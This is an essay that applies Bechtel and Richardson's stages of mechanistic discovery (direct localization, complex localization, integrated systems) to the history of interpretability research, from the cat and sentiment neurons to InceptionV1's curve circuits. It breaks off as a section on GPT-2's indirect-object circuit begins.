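# Whether mechanistic interpretability has retraced the path from direct localization to integrated systems

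## Bechtel and Richardson's three stages and how to recognize them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the parts inside a trained neural network do and how they together produce its output. Researchers have changed their minds more than once about what the parts are, starting with single neurons and moving on to other units. The philosophers of science William Bechtel and Robert Richardson found a common path through similar difficulties in the life sciences. On this path, researchers first hold one part responsible for an activity, then divide the activity among several parts working in sequence, and sometimes end with a system whose organization determines what each part does. The question is whether interpretability researchers have followed that path or have responded to each failure by choosing a new kind of part and starting again.

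Bechtel and Richardson described the path from direct localization to integrated systems in *Discovering Complexity* (1993), using cases from cell biology, neuroscience and genetics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* calls the book the earliest clear statement of the "new mechanism", a philosophical movement that bases scientific explanation on mechanisms more than on universal laws. Bechtel and Richardson define their terms in the two opening chapters, *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery* and *Complex Systems and Mechanistic Explanations*. Applying those terms to a neural network requires some knowledge of how it is built.

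### The inside of a trained network

An artificial neural network consists of "highly interconnected, neuron-like processing units", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* puts it. Each unit, or neuron, receives numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products. With inputs of 3 and 4 and weights of 2 and −1, the sum is 2. The neuron then usually applies a simple rule to the sum, such as turning any negative sum into zero. Without such a rule, many layers of neurons could compute only what one layer could. The number that a neuron puts out for a given input is its activation.

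Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its activations to the next. A layer's activations form a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, such as half of neuron 12 plus twice neuron 80. Many researchers think networks represent features, meaning properties of the input such as "this text is in French", as directions. One reason is that a layer can then store more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition.

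During training, a program runs the network on many examples, measures the error of the output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Nobody decides what a given neuron should do, so if the parts have functions, they acquired them during training.

Most language models are transformers, which keep one vector for each word or word fragment in the text. Every layer reads these vectors and adds something to them. The layers contain neurons, which work on one position in the text at a time, and attention heads, which carry information between positions. A head scores the available positions for their relevance to the current one, then adds a score-weighted mixture of their contents to the current position's vector. A name at the start of a sentence can therefore affect the prediction at its end.

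Researchers often investigate what a part does by ablation, which means removing its output or overwriting it, for example with zero or its average value, and observing what changes. The best-known precedent is from nineteenth-century physiology, when experimenters destroyed regions of animals' brains and looked for deficits. Networks are much easier to study this way than brains, because a researcher can read every activation, overwrite any of them and run the same input again. But inferring a part's function from the effects of damaging it is as risky as it ever was. Bechtel and Richardson repeat the psychologist Richard Gregory's warning that a radio may hum when someone removes a resistor, but it would still be a mistake to call the resistor a hum-suppressor.

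Neuropsychologists speak of a double dissociation when one injury impairs task X and spares task Y while another injury does the reverse. They have often inferred that the two tasks use separate pathways. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, grants that a double dissociation alone does not justify this inference, because Plaut and colleagues (1996) produced double dissociations in a single network without separate pathways. He adds that the network could show them only because different parts of it carried out different processing tasks. The damage therefore did reveal some division of labor, though a looser one than the neuropsychologists had inferred.

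### One part, several parts, an organized whole

A mechanistic explanation accounts for a system's behavior by the functions of its parts and the interactions between them. Bechtel and Richardson break the search for such an explanation into decomposition, which divides the system's activity into component tasks, and localization, which assigns a task to a part that performs it.

Bechtel and Richardson write that a functional unit can be spread through a system rather than confined to one region, and that experimenters may have evidence that such a unit exists before they can locate it. A direction that involves every neuron in a layer can therefore be a part in their sense, and so can a group of attention heads from different layers. They require that a part really perform the task, so a convenient label for a pattern in the data does not qualify.

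Researchers can work upward from the parts, by damaging or stimulating them, or downward from the task, by guessing how a system might do it and then looking for parts that fit. Both approaches have led to mistakes. Working downward, the chemist Justus Liebig proposed a complete scheme of animal nutrition in 1842, based on the composition of food and waste. He assumed that animals only break substances down. His scheme fitted his data but failed when the physiologist Claude Bernard showed that animals also build substances up. Working upward, researchers can be misled by stimulation as well as by ablation, because stimulating a part may increase a behavior even if the part is not responsible for that behavior. Interpretability researchers face this problem when they increase an activation and watch the output change.

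In direct localization, researchers attribute a whole range of a system's behavior to a single part. One of Bechtel and Richardson's examples is the claim that the cell nucleus is responsible for genetic control. Such claims often guide the first models but seldom survive. The standard case in the study of language is Paul Broca's 1861 proposal that an area in the frontal cortex is responsible for articulate speech. Many of his readers took the proposal to cover language in general. Bechtel sees a virtue in such simple claims, because new evidence can readily show where they fall short and how to revise them.

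Complex localization assigns different tasks to several parts that interact in a simple, usually linear sequence. Carl Wernicke took this step in 1874, when he distinguished several language tasks and placed them in different areas of the brain that pass results from one to the next.

In an integrated system, the organization of the whole helps determine what each part does, often through feedback or mutual correction. Bechtel finds such a model for language in the work of the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. Electrical stimulation near the motor cortex disturbs speech movements, while stimulation farther in front of or behind it disturbs grammar and meaning. Areas where stimulation causes the same disturbance form rings. Deacon proposes that the areas in each ring are joined by two-way connections and settle together into a stable state before passing information on. The stimulation results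 show that many areas take part and that they differ, but the settling process is Deacon's hypothesis to explain these results.

A system can be integrated while every part keeps an identifiable task. Felleman and van Essen (1991) counted 32 regions in the macaque's visual system and roughly 300 connections between them, most running both ways. That is about a third of all possible connections. Neuroscientists still assign color mainly to some of these regions and shape or movement to others. Dense connections are therefore poor evidence against localization.

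Research on fermentation, the conversion of sugar into alcohol by yeast, went through all three stages. In 1897 Eduard Buchner produced fermentation in juice pressed from yeast that contained no living cells. He concluded that a single "dissolved substance, undoubtedly a protein" was responsible for the whole process, and he named it zymase. Some of his contemporaries argued that several enzymes (proteins that speed up particular reactions) must be involved, but they tied this proposal to an older doctrine about the special nature of living matter, and Buchner and others dismissed the proposal.

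Bechtel (1986) recounts in *Building Interlevel Theories* that fermentation in the juice slowed sharply after a few minutes. In 1906, Arthur Harden and William Young found that zymase needed a helper, a coenzyme that survived heating, and that adding phosphate temporarily sped up the reaction. The phosphate ended up in a sugar compound that itself fermented very slowly. Researchers in the field followed the maxim that any intermediate in fermentation must ferment as fast as sugar, so Harden and Young classified the compound as a by-product. It is actually an intermediate, and it fermented slowly because preparing the juice had destroyed some of the enzymes that act on it.

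After setting phosphate aside, chemists looked for a chain of reactions from sugar to alcohol. In 1914, Carl Neuberg and Johannes Kerb proposed a chain that ran through a compound called methylglyoxal, and their proposal was widely accepted for about twenty years. The chain was a complex localization, with a task for each step. Methylglyoxal failed the same maxim, since living cells could not ferment it. The experimenters had enforced the maxim against the correct candidate, but they excused the failure of methylglyoxal, an incorrect one, as an artifact of adding the substance from outside.

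The repair came in the early 1930s from research on muscle, which breaks down sugar in nearly the same way. Gustav Embden replaced the accepted intermediates with versions that carry phosphate. Otto Meyerhof and Karl Lohmann proposed that phosphate groups link the energy-releasing steps to the energy-consuming ones. By the end of the decade biochemists had a coherent picture. The cell uses ATP, a phosphate compound that stores energy, to prepare the sugar at the start, and later steps make ATP again. A coenzyme picks up hydrogen at a middle step and gives it up near the end, so it can be used at the middle step again. Explaining what the early steps accomplish, or what keeps them going, therefore requires mentioning the later ones. Bechtel, in *Biological Mechanisms*, remarks that biochemists still tend to draw the pathway as a straight line with the coenzymes at the side, which makes the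 cycles easy to miss.

Bechtel and Richardson explain the order of the stages largely by how people think. People follow step-by-step processes easily but struggle when more than a few variables interact, so they start with few parts and few interactions and add more when the evidence requires it. Bechtel and Richardson treat the resulting path as a kind of null hypothesis. If the history of a science departs from it, something else probably influenced that history, such as a new instrument or the mathematics available at the time. So if interpretability has kept to the path, this is evidence about how its researchers think as well as about networks.

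One difficulty in applying the third stage to networks is that most have no loops during a single run from input to output, so later layers cannot act on earlier ones. (A language model does take each word it produces as input for the next.) A trained network's weights also stay the same during the run, so each part applies one unchanging rule and, in that narrow sense, has a fixed function. But a part's role in the task can vary. For example, a head may contribute nothing while an earlier head is working and supply the answer when the earlier head stops, though it follows the same rule in both situations. This is the kind of dependence to look for in networks, but it runs only from earlier layers to later ones, and a strict reader of Bechtel and Richardson could object that it falls short of mutual correction.

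### How far the parts can be separated

Decomposition and localization work only if a system can be separated into parts to some degree. In "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962), Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if each part behaves almost independently of the others over short periods and depends on them only in an aggregate way over long periods. For example, if a thick wall separates two rooms, the temperature within each room evens out quickly, but heat passes through the wall slowly. To predict the temperature of one room over a day, it is enough to know the average temperature of the other.

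William Wimsatt quantified the idea as the strength of the interactions between parts relative to the strength of those within them. When this ratio is close to zero, researchers can study the parts one at a time. The larger it is, the more error they should expect from doing so. Simon's example of a favorable case was chemistry. The forces inside an atomic nucleus involve energies of around 140 million electron volts, the bonds that hold a molecule together about 5 electron volts, and the bonds that fold a large molecule into shape about half an electron volt. These gaps are so wide that the boundaries of the parts are clear.

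Neural networks aren't designed with such a gap. In a simple network, the neurons within a layer don't act on each other, only on neurons in the next layer, and commonly on all of them. If a network has nearly separable parts, training produced them, and researchers have to find their boundaries.

Simon also had a general argument for expecting separable parts. Suppose two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 pieces each, and customers keep interrupting them. One assembles stable units of ten pieces, then combines the units, and loses only a little work at each interruption. The other must fit all the pieces before anything holds together, and starts over every time. By analogy, evolution should reach complex systems sooner when stable subassemblies are available. Bechtel and Richardson accept that complex systems may arise this way but doubt that their parts stay separable. Wimsatt and the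 biologist Richard Levins pointed out that parts, once combined, can specialize and adapt to each other until none of them works alone. Mitochondria, which supply a cell with most of its energy, were once independent organisms but can now be understood only as components of the cell.

The objection applies with more force to trained networks. Ordinary training adjusts the weights together from the start instead of assembling finished units, so the parts adapt to one another throughout. Division of labor can still emerge. Bechtel cites a 1991 experiment in which Jacobs, Jordan and Barto gave a system three small networks, plus a fourth that selected which of them should respond, and trained it to report either the identity or the location of a letter. One network came to handle location, and another, with an additional layer of neurons, came to handle identity, though nobody had assigned the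 tasks. But the designers had separated the networks in advance, so the experiment shows that training can distribute tasks among existing parts and leaves open whether training creates the parts.

### When a localization fails

Bechtel and Richardson call decomposition and localization heuristics, rules of search that make a hard problem manageable by assuming something about the answer. A heuristic fails systematically, wherever its assumption is false. Their example is BACON, an early artificial intelligence program that rediscovered Boyle's law from Boyle's own data but could never have found a law outside the mathematical forms it was built to try. The three stages are likewise a common route based on a fallible assumption, and a science need not reach the last one. Bechtel and Richardson think researchers often learn more from a failed decomposition than from a successful one, because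 the failure exposes influences that the first model left out.

Bechtel and Richardson distinguish two diagnoses. In a false localization, the system has parts with functions, but researchers have assigned the functions wrongly. They may have picked the wrong parts at the right level, as Neuberg and Kerb did with methylglyoxal, or worked at the wrong level, like someone looking for the rules of chess in the wood of the pieces. The more radical diagnosis is that the system is minimally decomposable or not decomposable at all, because its parts depend so heavily on one another that studying them separately hides what matters most.

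Correcting a false localization requires identifying better parts, while explaining a barely decomposable system requires an account of its organization, which better parts alone will not supply. The two conditions can look alike in experiments because predictions fail in both. A researcher who has tried one kind of part without success can always propose another, and no number of failures proves that the right parts do not exist. *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences* draws the stronger conclusion that localization and decomposition often fail for complex biological systems.

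Research can also leave this path. Chapter 9 of *Discovering Complexity* covers highly interconnected networks, and its last section is titled "Mechanistic Explanations without Functional Decomposition and Localization", according to the contents list on AbeBooks. Such an explanation still refers to parts and connections, but it doesn't assign any part a recognizable share of the task, and the behavior emerges from the network as a whole. One of the chapter's examples is parallel distributed processing, the neural-network research of the 1980s. Bechtel and Richardson thus treated the predecessors of today's models as a case where localization fails, whereas most interpretability research assumes that it can work in today's models.

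Chapter 5 covers the rejection of mechanism, mainly by the physiologist Pierre Flourens, who defended the integrity of the nervous system, and the vitalists, who held that mechanisms could not account for life. It ends with a section called "Settling for Descriptions", on how researchers who give up on parts can still describe what the system does. For a neural network, the equivalent would be a good summary of what its internal states contain, with no account of which part does what. Fermentation research shows the drawback of giving up on parts. Bechtel observes that the biologists who insisted on the organized cell were in one respect nearer the truth than Buchner. But they had no research strategy of their own, and the evidence for the cell's organization came from chemists who were looking for single enzymes.

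### Five questions for each case

The cases from interpretability differ in their networks, tools and decades. Five questions make them comparable.

The kind of part matters, and so does how researchers arrived at it. The part may be a neuron, an attention head, a direction or a piece of the weights. Some parts belong to the network's design, while others are the output of a further procedure, so the result also depends on that procedure's assumptions.

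**What function do researchers give it?** Researchers can base a part's function on watching it work or on their idea of how the task ought to be done. Bechtel illustrates the difference with James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. An engineer who planned the job as a computer program would have one step measure the speed, another compare it with a target and a third calculate a correction. Watt's governor instead has weighted arms that swing outward as the engine turns faster and close the steam valve as they rise. Each of its parts has a function, but none of those functions matches a step in the engineer's program.

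**Do the parts' effects add up?** One of Wimsatt's conditions for a merely aggregative system, a heap of contributions with no organization that matters, is that the parts neither assist nor inhibit each other. Ablation allows a rough check, which is an addition to Bechtel and Richardson's scheme and not part of it. Take the effect of removing A and B together, and subtract the effects of removing each alone:

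interaction = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B)

If removing A lowers performance by 1 point, removing B has no effect, and removing both lowers it by 5 points, the interaction is 5 − 1 − 0 = 4 points. An experimenter who removed them only one at a time would have concluded that A matters little and B not at all.

| How the parts relate | Cost of removing A | Cost of removing B | Cost of removing both | Interaction |
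|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| A works only through B, and B only on what A delivers | 5 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| Each can largely cover for the other | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

A nonzero result does not show that a system is integrated, because a plain chain, the model case of complex localization, gives a negative number. A positive number points to redundancy, but B may have been doing the same work as A all along, or it may have changed what it did once A was removed. Only the second case fits the description of an integrated system. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to record B's output with A present and with A removed.

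The scale of measurement can also create an interaction or hide one. For example, once a model's performance has dropped to guessing, removing more parts cannot lower it further. The check also covers only pairs, and ten parts allow 1,023 combinations of removals, of which 10 are single parts and 45 are pairs. Bechtel and Richardson take a similar example from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. If ten genes with two versions each are inherited independently, a biologist can track them one by one, but if they are linked, the biologist has to consider over a thousand combinations.

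A proposed localization can fail in several ways, which do not all point to the same diagnosis. A part may respond to things outside its supposed function, or removing it may change too little or too much. A proposed set of parts may reproduce the network's behavior on the inputs researchers chose but fail on others.

**How did researchers repair it?** They can give the same part a different function, add parts, change the kind of part, or explain how the parts affect one another. They can also revise their view of what needs explaining, as biologists did when they stopped regarding metabolism as a source of heat and saw that it converts the energy in food into ATP. Or they can take one of the exits in chapters 5 and 9. A repair can combine several of these. In 1933, Embden changed the parts by replacing one set of intermediates with another at the same level. This also helped turn a chain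 into an integrated system, because the phosphate in his new intermediates linked the late steps of the process to the early ones.

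## Early networks: from single detector neurons to curve circuits

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, asked whether a network could learn to detect faces without being told which pictures contained them. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections to reconstruct the frames from its own activations. Training took three days on 1,000 machines. The idea came partly from neuroscience, where "grandmother neuron" is an informal name for a cell that responds only to one person or one kind of object.

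The researchers then tested the neurons one at a time on 37,000 pictures, of which 13,026 showed faces. For each neuron they tried 20 thresholds, counted every picture that activated the neuron above the threshold as a face, and kept the best score. The best neuron was right 81.7% of the time, whereas always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%. A similar test with cat faces identified what became known as the "cat neuron", which scored 74.8%, against the same 64.8% for always answering "no".

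Picking the best neuron and threshold on the test pictures inflates such scores, but not by much here. The best neuron in an untrained copy of the network scored 66.0% on cats after the same selection. As another control, Le and colleagues removed every training picture in which a standard program found a face. The best neuron's score on faces then fell to 72.5%, slightly below the 74% of the best simple filter, so the selectivity came from the faces in the training data. Still, the cat neuron misclassified a quarter of the pictures. Le and colleagues also never ablated it, so their evidence shows what it responds to but not what the rest of the network does with its output.

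In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent language model for a month to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without telling it which reviews were favorable. The model reads text one character at a time and carries the values of its 4,096 neurons forward from each character to the next. When they fitted a simple classifier to these values, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights toward zero, they noticed that one neuron stood out. A threshold on that neuron alone sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 together.

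They also fixed the neuron's value at 1 or −1 while the model wrote new reviews. The reviews were favorable or unfavorable accordingly, although some unfavorable ones contained a friendly sentence. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) describes how an attacker could use the same method to control the tone of fake reviews.

### Which of these claims is direct localization

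The claim about the cat neuron is too modest to count as direct localization, because Le and colleagues assigned only one component task, detecting cats, to one part of the network. A network for reconstructing video frames might perform many such tasks.

The sentiment neuron is the better example. Radford and colleagues wrote that they had found "a single unit which performs sentiment analysis", a task for which other researchers built entire systems. Their claim resembles Buchner's about zymase. However, the finding is a direct localization of only one ability, because the network's task was to predict every kind of text that appears in reviews.

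The evidence doesn't establish that the sentiment neuron "performs" the classification. To classify "not bad" correctly, the network has to combine the two words. In a recurrent network, each neuron's next value depends on the previous values of the others, so the sentiment neuron may hold a running result that many other neurons help to compute. Fixing its value shows that the model's later output depends on that neuron, but bypasses the computation that normally sets the value.

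The two accuracy figures also don't show that the other neurons lack the information. If ten of them carried rough copies of it, the single neuron would still score 92.30%, and the classifier's penalty would still favor using just one. A comparison with the remaining 4,095 neurons on their own would be more informative.

The label "sentiment" is also too broad, and "sentiment in product reviews" would have been a safer description of the ability. On a set of phrases labeled for opinion, which the training text matched poorly, a classifier using all 4,096 numbers scored 88.5%, compared with 93.3% for a system trained for such tasks. On Yelp reviews of businesses, increasing the number of labeled examples ten-thousandfold raised accuracy by little more than one point. Radford and colleagues suggested that a model trained on product reviews is insensitive to things like hospitality and atmosphere.

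### Labels for every neuron, and whether neurons are special

Two years after the cat neuron, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were already questioning the focus on single neurons. The usual way to interpret a neuron was to collect the pictures that activate it most and look for what they share. Szegedy and colleagues did this for neurons and for random directions in the space of activations, both in a network trained on handwritten digits and in the image classifier AlexNet. In both networks, the pictures for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a neuron. They concluded that the information lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

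If that is right, calling a neuron a cat detector is arbitrary, because almost any mixture of neurons could be given a label too. But the test relied on looking at the few pictures that produced the strongest activation, and with only ten digits to choose from, it is easy to get a row of pictures that look alike. Sutskever co-wrote both this paper and the later one on the sentiment neuron, so at least one of the people who raised the doubt kept looking for meaningful neurons.

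Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgment by eye with a measurement. They studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. Researchers usually count all the copies as one neuron, whose activations form a map of the picture. Bau and colleagues assembled pictures in which people had marked where each of 1,197 visual concepts appears, such as lamps, wheels, stripes or the color red. For each neuron they marked the top 0.5% of its activations across all positions and pictures. They then compared the marked regions with those of every concept:

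score = area covered by both ÷ area covered by either

A neuron counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, since two equally large regions pass it if they overlap by 8% of each. However, high scores are hard to reach. If a concept covers 5% of the picture and a neuron marks only 0.5% of the picture, the score can't exceed 0.1 even if every mark is correct.

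Human raters checked the labels. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places, 194 of 256 neurons had an interpretation that the raters accepted. For those neurons, raters found 71% of the automatic labels descriptive, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they found only 37% of the automatic labels descriptive, partly because the list of concepts had few suitable names for simple patterns.

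Bau and colleagues then tested Szegedy and colleagues' conclusion by rotating the layer, which replaces its neurons with an equal number of mixtures of them. For example, if one neuron responds to dogs and another to lamps, rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives one mixture that adds their activations and one that subtracts them. The first responds to both dogs and lamps. Later layers could undo the rotation exactly, so the network would classify pictures as well as before. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, whereas it should have stayed about the same if random directions were as interpretable as neurons.

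This is good evidence that neurons in that network are special directions, at least for concepts that people had named in advance, but not that they are special in every network. Adding batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, significantly reduced the interpretability of the neurons, while accuracy on the task rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspected that the rescaling lets the network rotate its internal axes during training. Whether neurons are the right parts to study may therefore depend on a training detail that has little to do with what the network can do.

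In Bechtel and Richardson's scheme, these labels form a list of parts, each with a proposed task. Nobody had yet said how the tasks combine, so the list fell between direct and complex localization.

### Selectivity and importance

A neuron can respond to one kind of thing and still make no difference to the output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested the connection in three image classifiers, from a small network for handwritten digits to a 50-layer one for photographs. They measured how strongly each neuron favored one class of picture:

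selectivity = (mean activation for its favorite class − mean for all other classes) ÷ (sum of the two means)

A neuron that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores (9 − 1) ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.8. The researchers then set each neuron to zero in turn and measured how much worse the network performed.

Selective neurons were no more important than the others. In the digit network, the correlation between the rankings by selectivity and by importance was 0.095, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. In a network trained on small photographs it was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less, though nearly all of that effect came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that had memorized their training data depended more on individual neurons than networks that handled new pictures well. They warned that methods built on highly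 selective neurons may be misleading.

This experiment is limited as evidence about localization because it measured selectivity for classes, such as "cat", and not for simpler features. A neuron that detects curves perfectly would score low, because curves appear in pictures of clocks, cups and wheels. Morcos and colleagues say that the result may not carry over to features.

The other limit is that removing neurons one at a time can miss redundancy. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, report that a later study confirmed the result for single removals, but when it removed many neurons together, it found signs that selectivity helps. They also cite Ukita (2018), who found that removing neurons tuned to a particular orientation did more damage than removing less tuned ones.

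Instead of ablating neurons, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the networks did not need to learn class selectivity, and in some cases it made them worse. Selectivity may still help networks learn, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found it important during the first rounds of training. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), Hu, Jiang and colleagues cite the study by Morcos and colleagues and a 2026 study by Dipani and Ratan Murty for the claim that selectivity predicts importance poorly. They also cite experiments in which changing an interpretable neuron did alter a model's behavior. They treat a neuron's selectivity and its causal contribution as separate questions, each needing its own evidence.

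### Ten neurons that detect curves

By 2020 researchers disagreed about whether neurons had meaningful functions at all. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed to settle the matter by examining one network in great detail. They chose InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories, and made three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can rigorously study and understand them.
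2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and tasks.

Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative and compared them with the three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. Their third claim had the least support. They had seen curve detectors in four kinds of network, but called this evidence anecdotal.

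In the first claim, the parts are directions, although most of the features described afterward were single neurons. The wording allowed for other directions wherever neurons proved unsuitable.

Their main example was a family of ten neurons in an early layer called 3b. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at its own preferred orientation, and together they cover nearly the full circle. Curves were a useful test case because they are easy to draw and fall between edges, which most researchers agreed networks detect, and faces or ears, which many doubted networks detect. Olah and colleagues gave seven lines of evidence that these neurons detect curves.

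| What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|
| Computed a picture that activates the neuron as strongly as possible | It shows a curve |
| Collected the photographs that activate it most | They contain curves at the expected orientation |
| Drew artificial curves, lines and corners | The neuron responds strongly only to curves near its orientation |
| Rotated photographs that activate it | Its response fades as that of the next neuron in the family rises |
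| Read the weights coming into it | They describe a method for detecting curves |
| Traced where its output goes | Later neurons for circles, spirals and 3D curvature use it |
| Set weights by hand to follow the same method | The result closely mimics the original neurons |

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) more closely examined one of the ten, neuron 3b:379. It is active in about 11% of cases. Many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. To check, they traced which neurons in the previous layer had caused the response and computed pictures of what those neurons had detected. The pictures showed the curves in the photographs. Simple drawings of curves, without clocks, also produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average.

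Without seeing the activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way, and no curve. His labels matched the neuron's response well when the response was strong. But strong responses are so rare that most of the pictures he would call curves produce a weak response or none. When the photographs were weighted by activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output. The team attributed much of the rest to labeling errors, because tracing the responses revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. They suggested that the neuron was better than a person at spotting these curves.

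The neuron may well be right when it disagrees with the labels, but assuming that it always is means the labels can't count as evidence against it. The drawn curves are stronger evidence, since the researchers knew exactly what each drawing contained. They also exposed a weakness in the neuron, whose activation could shift by several standard deviations after barely visible changes in orientation or curvature. *Curve Detectors* concludes that any second function would have to be rare, which doesn't rule one out.

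### How the weights build a curve

Unlike earlier work on detector neurons, this research explains where the response comes from. InceptionV1 detects curves in stages. Neurons in an early layer detect edges, and those in the next layer detect small nested curves and lines with other lines sticking out of them. In layer 3a, neurons detect lines and simple curves, though these early curve detectors also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees. The detectors in 3b do not respond to the turned curves.

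The weights from an early curve detector in 3a to a later one in 3b form a five-by-five grid, with one weight for each relative position. When the two detectors respond to similar orientations, the positive weights trace out a curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The later neuron therefore activates when the earlier one detects short pieces of curve at several points along the same arc. When the two respond to opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve facing the wrong way suppresses the later neuron's response. For detectors with other orientations, the whole pattern of weights rotates to match.

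In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account by building an artificial version of the circuit, setting its weights by hand according to the method they had inferred from the trained network. When they showed both versions drawn curves of many radii and orientations, the artificial neurons responded in approximately the same way as the trained ones.

This is stronger evidence than a matching label, because a wrong account of the method would probably have produced neurons that behave differently. It shows that the method is sufficient for detecting curves, but it can't show that the trained network uses nothing else. Olah and colleagues acknowledge a long tail of small weights whose role they do not understand. Two sets of neurons can also respond alike to clean drawings but differently to photographs.

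The account is a complex localization, since detectors for lines and simple curves pass their results to the later curve detectors, much as the areas do in Wernicke's model of language. A researcher can describe what an early curve detector does without mentioning the later ones. The discovery is that the neurons at each stage have tasks that people can name, and that the weights between them make sense in terms of those tasks. The one-way sequence was already known, since the designers of InceptionV1 built each layer to feed the next.

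Another circuit in the same network comes slightly closer to an integrated system. Over several layers, InceptionV1 has one path for dog heads facing left and another for dog heads facing right. Each path inhibits the other at every step, which sharpens the difference between them, and then both feed neurons that respond to either direction. A left-path neuron's contribution therefore depends partly on activity in the right path. But the neuron's role stays the same throughout, and nothing later in the network corrects it.

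### Cars among the dogs

The same research found neurons that no single label fits. Neuron 55 in layer 4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic. The pictures they computed to activate the neuron showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, so they rejected the idea that it responds to some subtle property cats and cars share, such as a common outline.

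Bau and colleagues had found similar cases three years earlier. In another network of the same design, one neuron responded to both horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets. They described these as generalizations, which is plausible for two four-legged animals or two smooth white shapes. But their method gave each neuron only its best-matching label, so they would have counted a neuron with two unrelated functions as a detector for just one of them.

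The car example shows that a network can mix features it has already told apart. In layer 4c, InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer instead spreads its information about cars over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues proposed that this superposition saves space and works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

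This is a serious problem for circuits made of neurons. If two connected neurons each have five unrelated functions, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which a researcher cannot read separately. The method that worked for curves depends on knowing what the neurons at both ends of a weight represent.

Even without mixed neurons, the parts of a vision network that recognize different categories are hard to separate. Andrade (2025) pruned a vision network to find a smaller circuit for each image category. The circuits kept 90.9% of the full network's accuracy on average, but they shared much of their structure. A vision network can therefore have identifiable circuits and still fall well short of near decomposability.

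### Answers to the five questions

| | Cat neuron | Sentiment neuron | Labels for every neuron | Curve circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of part | The best-scoring neuron | A neuron that stood out in a classifier | All neurons in a layer | Families of neurons and the weights between them |
| Function | Detecting cat faces | Sentiment analysis as a whole | Detecting the best-matching named concept | Detecting curves at one orientation from simpler lines and curves |
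| Do effects add up? | Untested | Untested, since researchers fixed the neuron's value and removed nothing | Untested | Inputs add up, outputs need not |
| Main weakness | Wrong on a quarter of test pictures | Performs less well outside product reviews | One label even where two concepts fit | Polysemantic neurons in later layers |

Ablating a curve circuit can show an interaction between inputs that simply add, because a curve detector, like most neurons, turns a negative sum into zero. (Olah and colleagues ignore one intermediate rule of this kind when they read the weights.) Suppose two early curve detectors contribute 4 and 3, and a detector for the opposite orientation contributes −5. The sum, and so the output, is 2. Removing either or both of the first two makes the sum negative, so the output falls by 2 in each case. The interaction, which is the joint effect minus the two separate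 effects, is 2 − 2 − 2 = −2. A researcher who has the weights can see why, but one who has only the ablation results might take the two detectors for successive steps in a chain.

The move from single neurons to curve circuits looks like the move from Broca to Wernicke, because researchers added parts and described how they connect. But they did not use this approach to repair the earlier claims that had run into trouble. When biochemists replaced zymase with a chain of reactions, they were still explaining fermentation. The work on curve circuits explains a different ability in a different network, and does not explain how the sentiment neuron gets its value.

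Olah and colleagues hoped to deal with polysemantic neurons either by "unfolding" a network into one whose neurons each have a single function, or by training networks that never form polysemantic neurons. Under both proposals, researchers would still explain networks through circuits, but those circuits would consist of single-function neurons.

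## Language-model circuits whose parts compensate for one another

The curve circuits explain one early step in recognizing an image. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how a language model performs a complete task, from the words of a sentence to the model's answer. They assigned functions to the attention heads in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each.

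The task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A language model gives every possible next word a score, and Wang and colleagues subtracted the score of "John" from the score of "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences with varying names, the difference averaged 3.56, large enough to make the right name about 35 times as likely as the other. The right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

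### From the repeated name to the answer

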